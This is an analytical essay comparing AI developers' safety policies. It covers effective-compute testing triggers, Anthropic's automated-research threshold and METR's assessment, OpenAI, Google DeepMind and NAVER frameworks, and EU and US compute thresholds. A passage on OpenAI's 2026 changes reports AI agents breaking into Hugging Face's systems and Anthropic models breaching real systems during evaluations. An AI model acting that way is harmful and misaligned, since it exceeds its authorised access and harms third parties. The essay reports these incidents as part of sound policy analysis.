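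The rules for unreleased models are narrower than they were in February. Version 3.0 covered any internal model that posed significant extra risk under one of the policy's thresholds, which include biological weapons. Version 3.4 covers only risks from automated research and from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model significantly exceeds earlier ones in these risks. A model that was much better at biology, but not riskier in these two ways, would need no analysis until its release. The requirement also applies only to models already in use within the company, whereas the fourfold rule applied during training.

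Staff must already have some idea of an internal model's risks to decide whether it needs a risk analysis. The fourfold rule avoided this problem by using an easy measurement to decide when to do the laborious analysis. This is a good reason to have some numerical trigger, even an imprecise one.

The lack of a number matters more when progress is fast. At the average pace in Anthropic's earlier figures, the old six-month limit would have run out before effective compute rose fourfold. At twice that pace, effective compute would rise fourfold in about 3.4 months and nearly twelvefold in six months. Anthropic therefore dropped the fourfold rule at about the time the rule might have begun to set the testing schedule. Frequent releases probably make up for much of the rule's absence, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change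 suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its February announcement, Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. It did not mention effective compute.

The ambiguity was about whether models had crossed capability thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would give it clear evidence to show governments and other companies, but it found models that had approached a threshold without definitely passing it. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies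 also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Effective compute could not have solved this problem, because it can show that a model is due for testing but not whether someone could use the model to make a weapon. Ambiguous test results make a testing trigger somewhat less valuable, since the precise timing of tests matters less if they can't settle that question.

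The other two reasons are about collective action. Anthropic had put its level 3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. For higher levels, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop while less careful competitors carried on. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

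Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the change in a personal capacity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments, and that he now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky's main argument is that staff are under pressure to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would force the company to stop work until it achieves nearly impossible security. He doesn't believe this led to unreasonable decisions, but he thinks risk assessments are more honest when their conclusions can't force such a halt.

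This argument applies strongly to the old "1x" rule, under which a measurement of effective compute could halt a training run. It applies only weakly to the fourfold rule, which required a round of tests that Anthropic was running for most major releases anyway. Karnofsky's broader objection, that fixed commitments can divert effort from more useful safety work, could apply to a fixed testing interval. In 2024, Anthropic made a similar complaint about its three-month testing cycle.

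Still, Anthropic could have used a fourfold rise to define "significantly more capable" and chose not to. Perhaps the measurement added little once the company was testing nearly everything it released. That could explain why one company dropped the trigger, but it would be a weak reason for a legislator to avoid it, since other companies may be less willing to test.

### What critics thought Anthropic had given up

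Thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, most importantly its promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Thezvi also argued that Anthropic had made future coordination between companies and governments harder, but gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance. Thezvi described the press coverage as oversimplified but not wrong, including a *Wall Street Journal* headline that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments.

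In a follow-up post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reviewed the new text and found nothing likely to bind the company in an important way. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so readers mainly have to trust the company. The post cites another critic, Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic failed to meet the standards it recommends for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance would have largely failed.

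These criticisms are mostly about pausing, but the testing rule also became less firm. Under the old rule, an employee who saw a measured ratio of 4.5 and no full assessment could have reported a clear breach. Now they would have to argue that the model was "significantly" more capable, and managers could reasonably disagree. The change made less difference to people outside the company, because Anthropic had never told them the ratio.

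Outsiders can now read the reasoning in a Risk Report and check whether the report appeared on time. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. These rules check the quality of an assessment better than the old policy did, but Anthropic has more freedom to decide when an individual model needs an assessment.

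### Four versions of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to identify when AI speeds up its own development. Version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, separated "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" from the easier task of automating entry-level research. Version 2.2 set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at about a thousandfold rise in effective compute in one year. The table shows later changes to the definition.

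| Version | In force from | When a model or the company crosses the threshold | Role of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Effective compute rises, or looks set to rise, about a thousandfold in a year | Defines the threshold |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress is double what it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation | Example only |
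| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate of the past, and further acceleration must seem likely | Example only |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that progress means improvement in AI's aggregate capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity. Researchers who produce twice as many experiments do not necessarily produce better models twice as fast, because they may run short of computing power or may already have tried the best ideas.

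In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold rise. An 18-fold rise is only about 1.3 years of progress, because each year's gain multiplies the last. If raw compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year.

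The thousandfold and 81-fold figures both correspond to progress at twice the normal pace. They differ more than tenfold because the first is based on 35-fold growth in a normal year and the second on ninefold growth. A statute that used either number would need to state exactly which kinds of progress the baseline includes.

Under version 3.1, progress could count as dramatic acceleration even if its actual pace had not changed. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year, but a chip shortage would now reduce it to threefold without AI's help. If AI research tools keep it at ninefold, progress is double what it would otherwise have been, because two years at threefold also give ninefold. Version 3.4 addresses this by also requiring double the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that pace was ninefold a year,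 crossing the threshold would require 81-fold progress in a year.

Anthropic made this change to detect the start of progress that keeps accelerating. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace may stay steady. The change is sensible, but it requires Anthropic to estimate what would have happened without AI and to decide which earlier period was the fastest. The company acknowledged in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Measuring effective compute more accurately would help with only part of this difficulty.

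### A capability index instead of effective compute

Anthropic tracks its pace of progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the scale that Ho and his colleagues built, Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A developer can compare how quickly its models' numbers rise in two periods. If its best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

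METR's central estimate for Anthropic was that AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 from a card for a smaller Haiku model.

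An index has a real advantage for this purpose. Ho and his colleagues assumed that their score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If I is the index score and E is effective compute, then:

I = c + s · log E

Here c is a constant and s is the slope. The old and new rates of improvement are both proportional to s, so s cancels out when the developer divides one by the other. The developer therefore doesn't need to know s, the source of so much uncertainty in the earlier comparison of Claude 2.0 with Claude 3 Opus. The index works better here because the threshold depends on how much faster progress has become, not on how much compute that progress is equivalent to.

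The slope still has to stay the same over time. If the benchmarks reward the kind of training that developers have recently expanded, newer models will gain more points for the same rise in effective compute, and part of the acceleration in the index will come from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic also runs its own version of the index, so an outsider would need to know which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them.

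Using an index also leaves uncertainty near the threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the normal pace includes the required doubling, but also much smaller accelerations. The policy treats a ninefold annual rise in effective compute as normal, so 1.5 times that pace is a 27-fold rise and 2.8 times is about 470-fold. The central estimate of 1.9 gives a 65-fold rise, a little short of the 81-fold rise that a doubling would produce. An estimate that looks fairly precise as a ratio of speeds becomes a very wide range of effective compute, so a legislator would do better to write a rule about acceleration in terms of speed.

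The result also depends on three unreleased models in METR's data, which finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi argues that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Outsiders can calculate a capability index for public models without knowing how much compute the models used, but from those models alone they could have missed this acceleration.

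An index alone can't show why progress has sped up, and Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the cause. METR needed internal data and interviews to rule out faster growth in training compute and to attribute most of the acceleration to AI. The interviews also illustrate Anthropic's distinction between productivity and progress. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if that self-reported figure is too high, it is so far above 1.9 that a rule based on productivity could have led to a very different result from one based on model capabilities.

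### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

People with access to similar evidence disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the group's later findings and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

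Zinner quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, days before it declared on 10 November that it had. The declaration was about the expected course of the company's research, so, as Zinner points out, it could be true even if the newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 allows this because Anthropic can cross the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubled rate of progress.

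Allowing a forecast makes sense in a safety policy because a company can prepare before the evidence is conclusive, but a forecast would be harder to use in a statute. Two companies with the same index scores could make different forecasts, and only the one that expected faster progress would have new duties. A company could avoid those duties by forecasting slower progress, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the forecast was insincere.

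Outsiders also cannot easily resolve the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it. In his public statement, carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the policy.

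The exact date matters less than it did under the old policy. Version 2.2 would have required security against state-level attackers once Anthropic crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that level of protection for the industry but does not promise to achieve it alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and better tests of its safeguards. It has to delay development or release only in certain situations, for example if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

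On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 lets the company pause even when no threshold requires it, so Anthropic did not first have to determine whether its progress had sped up by 1.9 times or 2 times.

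## The triggers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Three other developers wrote triggers similar to Anthropic's fourfold rule. OpenAI chose a twofold rise in effective compute, Google DeepMind a sixfold one, and the South Korean internet company NAVER a sixfold rise in "performance". OpenAI dropped its ratio in April 2025, Google DeepMind had done so by the end of that year, and NAVER followed in July 2026. The three seem to have borrowed the idea more than developed it independently, and none published a way to measure the rise, so their use of it adds little evidence that effective compute works in practice.

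### OpenAI's twofold trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would run them before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. A dedicated team would report to the company's leadership and board every month.

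OpenAI didn't define effective compute, say how it would measure this or specify the starting point for the doubling. The starting point matters because companies train models of different sizes side by side. If OpenAI had just tested a small model, its next large model could have more than twice the small model's effective compute without being any better than the previous large model.

In a summary that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". That is clearer than "routinely", the word Anthropic later used for its preliminary checks. But without a definition of effective compute, nobody outside the company could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise.

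A twofold interval is demanding during a large training run. If a new model will have ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, it reaches the twofold mark 20% of the way through training and doubles again at 40% and 80%. In a 90-day run, the first two rounds of tests would start on days 18 and 36. If each round took about a month, the time Anthropic allowed for a full round, OpenAI's second round would have started before the first had finished. The rule was only practical if most of the tests were quick and largely automated.

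The reference to a breakthrough addresses a weakness in any trigger based on a ratio. Effective compute reflects better training methods only after the developer has trained a model with them and measured the result. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, its staff find a much more effective prompting technique, update their forecasts, and expect a model still in training to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. OpenAI would then hold back further development until it had suitable safeguards. A company that waited for the next doubling could lose much of that warning time.

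The reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024 look like the kind of breakthrough it had in mind. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. But OpenAI had to rate any model's risk before releasing it, so these ratings don't show that either trigger prompted the tests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly reported a rise in effective compute that led it to test a model.

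### From a ratio to a list of covered models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has no twofold trigger. OpenAI listed twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but did not mention this one. The framework now covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI's examples include:

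- every frontier model it plans to release
- any AI agent that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- incremental updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly much more capable

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI came closest to giving a reason when it explained why it needed faster tests. It said that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, with less training than before. GPT-5, released four months later, fits this description well. The twofold trigger could have missed it unless OpenAI had measured effective compute on the finished system.

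OpenAI now runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model reaches that score, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. A company that can easily test every model directly for dangerous abilities has much less need for effective compute as a preliminary check.

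However, OpenAI's second framework gives less protection during training than its first. The first required tests at every doubling of effective compute, whether or not OpenAI suspected a danger. Under the second, OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) for testing only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI also changed how it defined dangerous progress in automated research. In 2023, its example of fully autonomous research was a model that could find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency by itself. In 2025, it added a measure based on time, which is met when AI completes a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.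 Anthropic's later threshold also measures speed, but it requires a twofold acceleration rather than a fivefold one. Time is easier to measure than effective compute, but people can still disagree about what counts as a generation.

### OpenAI's changes after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet.

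OpenAI also required automated monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is one of its earlier models. Like Anthropic's "1x" rule, this rule compares each new model with a named one, but OpenAI did not specify how to make the comparison. A company could reasonably judge that a model was at Sol's level in coding but below it in hacking, which would leave it unclear whether the rule applied. The decision affects compute use, since OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

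The incidents also show that testing more often carries a risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. A trigger that calls for more hacking tests creates more opportunities for such accidents unless the company first secures the test environment. Neither a twofold nor a fourfold rule dealt with this risk, because both were meant to keep companies from testing too rarely.

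OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new Californian and European requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. None of the safeguards it described in August depended on a compute ratio.

### Google DeepMind's sixfold aim

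Google DeepMind announced its first policy of this kind on 17 May 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). In the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that it was "aiming to" test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A forum critique, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, objected that an aim is not a commitment. The objection is fair, though Google DeepMind also described the framework as exploratory and didn't plan to have it in place until early 2025.

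Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind defined effective compute, describing it as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one metric. This is close to Anthropic's definition, but because it includes model and dataset size, it can also account for a model that is too small for the amount of text it was trained on. However, Google DeepMind did not specify a baseline, a test or a curve, so two of its own teams could have followed the definition and obtained different ratios.

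The company estimated that a sixfold rise would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so if a developer increases both equally, each grows with the square root of compute. The square root of six is about 2.45, which is within the company's range. The estimate works when the whole rise comes from a bigger training run. If part of it comes from better methods, the model may not need to grow at all.

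Google DeepMind also planned a safety buffer, with tests meant to warn it before a model came within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability level. Because the testing interval was also sixfold, the plan left no margin for training during the tests, whereas Anthropic's fourfold interval had left some. Fine-tuning could make this worse. At Anthropic's rough estimate of a threefold gain a year, nearly three months of fine-tuning on top of a nearly sixfold rise would put the model about 7.9-fold ahead of the last one tested.

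If the three months are calendar months, effective compute would have to grow almost 1,300-fold a year for the sixfold condition to be met before the time limit. The time limit would therefore usually have applied first, as with Anthropic's rule.

The wording was easy to misread. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company would retest a model when the computing power used to train it rose sixfold or when it had been fine-tuned for three months. This leaves better methods out of the first trigger. It also describes three months of progress in fine-tuning techniques as three months of work on one model, which could be a very different interval.

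By version 3.0, quoted in METR's 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind had replaced the effective-compute ratio with a qualitative test. It assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Staff use automated benchmarks to help decide whether a version meets this test, for example at the end of a pretraining or post-training run. Google DeepMind explained that a material change can undermine the earlier argument that a model's risks are acceptable. That is a good reason to reassess improved models, but it doesn't explain why the company stopped using a sixfold rise in effective compute to identify them.

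Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, praised its stronger security standard but argued that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. There appears to be no published case of Google DeepMind applying the sixfold trigger. The company planned to put its framework into effect in early 2025 and had replaced the trigger by that December, so the trigger was in use for less than a year, if at all.

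### NAVER's sixfold rise in performance

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) appeared exactly one month after Google DeepMind's framework and used the same two numbers. NAVER set a goal of assessing frontier systems every three months for the risk that people might lose control of them, but wrote that it "will" assess a system sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It handled misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, under a separate procedure that did not use a performance ratio.

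NAVER did not define a sixfold increase in performance, and the phrase has no obvious meaning. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly cannot become six times as accurate. If performance is measured by reducible loss, with a slope of 0.05, a sixfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by only about 9%. Cutting the loss to a sixth would take nearly four million billion times as much compute. NAVER presumably meant something closer to Google DeepMind's measure. NAVER suggested that the amount of computing used for training, which in practice would be raw compute, could serve as an indicator because larger systems usually perform better.

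In July 2026, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced the sixfold and quarterly conditions with rules for AI services. NAVER said it made the change because it was building AI into more of its products, those products increasingly combined several models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act had come into force in January. It now considers what a service is for, how widely people will use it and whom it might harm. A service in a high-risk field with a large potential impact needs an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards.

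This change makes sense for a company like NAVER. A search assistant may use one large model and several small ones, so no single model's effective compute describes the whole product. The same model can also be harmless in a shopping service and risky in medicine. But NAVER also dropped the loss-of-control category that the trigger was written for, so the new framework addresses a different problem rather than improving the timing of the same tests.

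### The pattern in METR's comparison

When METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, and all three included an effective-compute ratio. By the December 2025 edition there were twelve policies, but METR quotes a ratio from only two, Anthropic's and NAVER's. Both companies dropped their ratios in 2026.

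| Developer | Original trigger | Was effective compute defined? | Strength of the promise | What replaced the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise, or three months (2023) | Yes, with suggested measures | Commitment | Regular Risk Reports and a judgement about "significantly more capable" models (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | More than twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | No | Firm: "will" | Tests for every frontier release and other listed cases (April 2025) |
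| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Yes, in general terms | Aim | Assessment of new models and of materially improved versions (by December 2025) |
| NAVER | Sixfold rise in performance, or three months (2024) | No; training compute suggested as an indicator | Goal for quarterly tests, firm for the sixfold rise | Assessment by type of service and impact (July 2026) |

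Several other companies in METR's comparison use a quick check to decide when to run more serious tests, as Anthropic did, but they don't convert the result into compute. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment during and after pretraining, before deployment and at least every six months, and examines any model with frontier abilities more closely. Meta tests an early checkpoint first and tests the model further if it performs well enough. Magic, which builds coding models, planned to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark.

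A fixed score like Magic's is easy for outsiders to check and requires no slope or baseline. But developers can train towards the benchmark, and after a model passes the mark, the score no longer indicates when to test the next one, whereas a ratio can be used again after every test.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, relies on other developers' results. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below a dangerous threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This rule is sensible and easy to apply for a company behind the frontier, but the most advanced developer would have no stronger model to compare its own with.

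Most of these companies kept the idea of a simple check followed by a thorough one, but dropped effective compute as the unit. This is some evidence that benchmark scores and development stages are easier to use than effective compute, at least for companies that release models often and would test them before release anyway.

### Independent choices or a shared source

The four companies probably did not each work out independently that effective compute was the best way to schedule tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the idea is practical. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its first policy and published a general outline for such policies a few days later. OpenAI's framework, published that December, has a similar structure. OpenAI credited other organisations' work on responsible scaling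 policies and linked to METR's outline.

Google DeepMind's first framework cites METR's outline and both companies' policies, and thanks METR for its expertise. NAVER did not credit Google DeepMind for its own trigger, but it is probably not a coincidence that NAVER combined a sixfold rise with a three-month limit so soon after Google DeepMind published the same pair.

The measure may still be useful even though it was borrowed. METR specialises in testing AI models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had engineers who could have objected if the measure was useless. The two companies also chose different multiples, which suggests that they gave the rule some thought. But neither published an argument for its number or an example of the calculation. Their agreement is therefore closer to several companies accepting one expert proposal than to four separate successes. The other eight companies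 in METR's comparison could also have borrowed a ratio, but METR quotes none from them.

The later removals are also weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI emphasised faster releases, NAVER emphasised its services, and Anthropic's reasons were mostly about safeguards and politics. None of the three reported that it had tried and failed to measure effective compute, or that the measurement had worked well enough to keep.

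The lack of a shared measure also makes the multiples hard to compare. Twofold is the strictest trigger and sixfold the loosest only if every company uses the same baseline. On the capability scale that Ho and his colleagues built, a sixfold improvement under the Llama 3.1 slope is only about threefold under the Llama 2 slope. A company with a sixfold trigger and the Llama 3.1 slope would therefore have to test its model after a smaller improvement than a company with a fourfold trigger and the Llama 2 slope.

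## What a legal standard would need, and how the private triggers compare

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, unadjusted for efficiency, to decide which advanced AI models their laws cover. The companies' triggers would be hard to use instead, because each one compares a company's new model with one of its earlier models, and a law needs a threshold that applies to every company. A law can still give a private trigger legal force by requiring a company to follow its published safety policy. California does this, and New York will from January 2027, but both let the company rewrite the policy.

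### What current laws count

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as of July 2026, a model can qualify by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider then has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

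The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article gives algorithmic improvements as an example. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes the threshold as initial and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. Amending the threshold addresses the same problem as effective compute, but it changes the threshold for every model instead of adjusting each model's compute count. In July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

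The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Counting these later stages can matter now that developers spend more on them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With the same split, a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would total about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceed California's threshold.

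New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, but it added any model distilled from a frontier model. The amendments removed both provisions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's definition almost word for word.

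Dropping distillation left a gap in New York's coverage. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the output of a frontier model, and the small model performs nearly as well. The first New York version would have covered the small model, but it falls far below the compute threshold in the amended version and in California's law. A measure of effective compute based on test scores would catch it.

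| Law | Line | What the count includes | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | All computation used for training; the preamble mentions pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The Commission must amend it when necessary |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original run and later modifications | A state department reviews it by January 2027 and then yearly, but only the legislature can change it |
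| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original run and later modifications | The regulator's yearly reports, from 2028, may recommend updates |

California's Department of Technology must consider whether the definition still fits models at the frontier of AI development. New York doesn't require a comparable review of the compute threshold, although its regulator can raise the matter in its report. Both states reserve their heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that crossed the threshold would have lighter duties, so a threshold that is somewhat too low would do limited harm to start-ups.

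### A company's last model or one line for everyone

If a law regulated models based on how much effective compute had grown since a company's last tested model, it could cover a model with less effective compute and exempt one with more. Suppose company A last tested a model at 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP and now has one at 1.5 × 10²⁷, while company B last tested one at 10²⁵ and now has one at 5 × 10²⁵, all measured against the same baseline. Under a fourfold trigger, company B has to run its tests because its effective compute has risen fivefold. Company A does not, because its effective compute has only tripled, although its new model has 30 times as much as company B's.

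This makes sense for scheduling tests, since company A has fairly recent results for a model not much weaker than the new one, but not for deciding which of the two companies needs oversight.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues made a similar criticism of how Anthropic's first policy defined risk. One of its tentative thresholds compared the risk of AI misuse with the risk of misuse without AI. They objected that the baseline could fluctuate and that companies could pick whichever published estimate suited them. They preferred an absolute level of risk, and wanted a government or industry body to develop a standard version. Their argument applies at least as strongly to effective compute, where a company chooses the baseline, the test and the curve.

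Legislators could turn effective compute into an absolute measure by naming one reference method for every company. Suppose they keep California's 10²⁶ threshold but apply it to effective FLOP. A company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as the reference. The model has 1.2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, so the law covers it. If the regulator then adopts a newer reference method that halves the company's advantage, the same model has 6 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP and falls outside the law, even though the statutory threshold is the same.

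Updating the reference would therefore loosen the law, much as raising the number would, so it should go through the same public process. Otherwise an agency could greatly change the law's scope in what looks like a technical annex.

An absolute figure is also harder to measure than a ratio. Anthropic needed to extend its curve by a factor of about four from a model it had already trained. A regulator that could only afford reference models of up to 10²² FLOP would have to extend its curve ten-thousandfold to reach 10²⁶. If the true slope were 0.050 and the regulator estimated 0.052, a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP would appear to have about 8.4 × 10²⁵.

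One way to avoid this problem is to name a released model that is already close to the threshold and cover any model that performs at least as well. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models "of Sol capability or higher" works this way. Developers would all compare their models with the same one, and nobody would have to extrapolate very far. But there would be little reason to convert the result into FLOP, because the rule would be an ordinary capability test. It would also raise the usual question of how to treat a model that is better than the reference model at coding but worse at biology.

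### Six requirements

A rule about which models a law covers should have a definite meaning, and companies should be able to tell before training whether it applies to them. It should also give comparable results across companies, let outsiders check those results, be hard to manipulate and account for gains after pretraining. California's Legislature has already put some of these requirements into statute, telling the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple this is to work out and whether outsiders can verify it.

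The table compares the private triggers with a raw FLOP count on each requirement.

| Requirement | Private effective-compute triggers | Raw FLOP count |
|---|---|---|
| Definite meaning | General definitions from two developers; none fixed the baseline, test and curve | Mostly, though there is no standard counting method |
| Knowable before training | No, only a forecast is possible | Usually, from the planned chips and training time |
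| Comparable across companies | No common baseline | Yes, apart from differences in counting |
| Checkable by outsiders | No published ratios | Partly, from records of chips and models |
| Hard to manipulate | Depends on the test | Fairly hard, with gaps such as distillation |
| Covers gains after pretraining | Mostly through a time limit | Counts the computation but not the improvement |

Raw FLOP is less precise than it looks in a statute. There is no standard method for counting it across different network designs, and training increasingly involves several models that generate data for one another. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission study, thought the exact counting method was not critical because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Their argument is convincing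 for a model far above the threshold but less so for one just below it. Still, two companies counting FLOP are trying to measure the same physical quantity.

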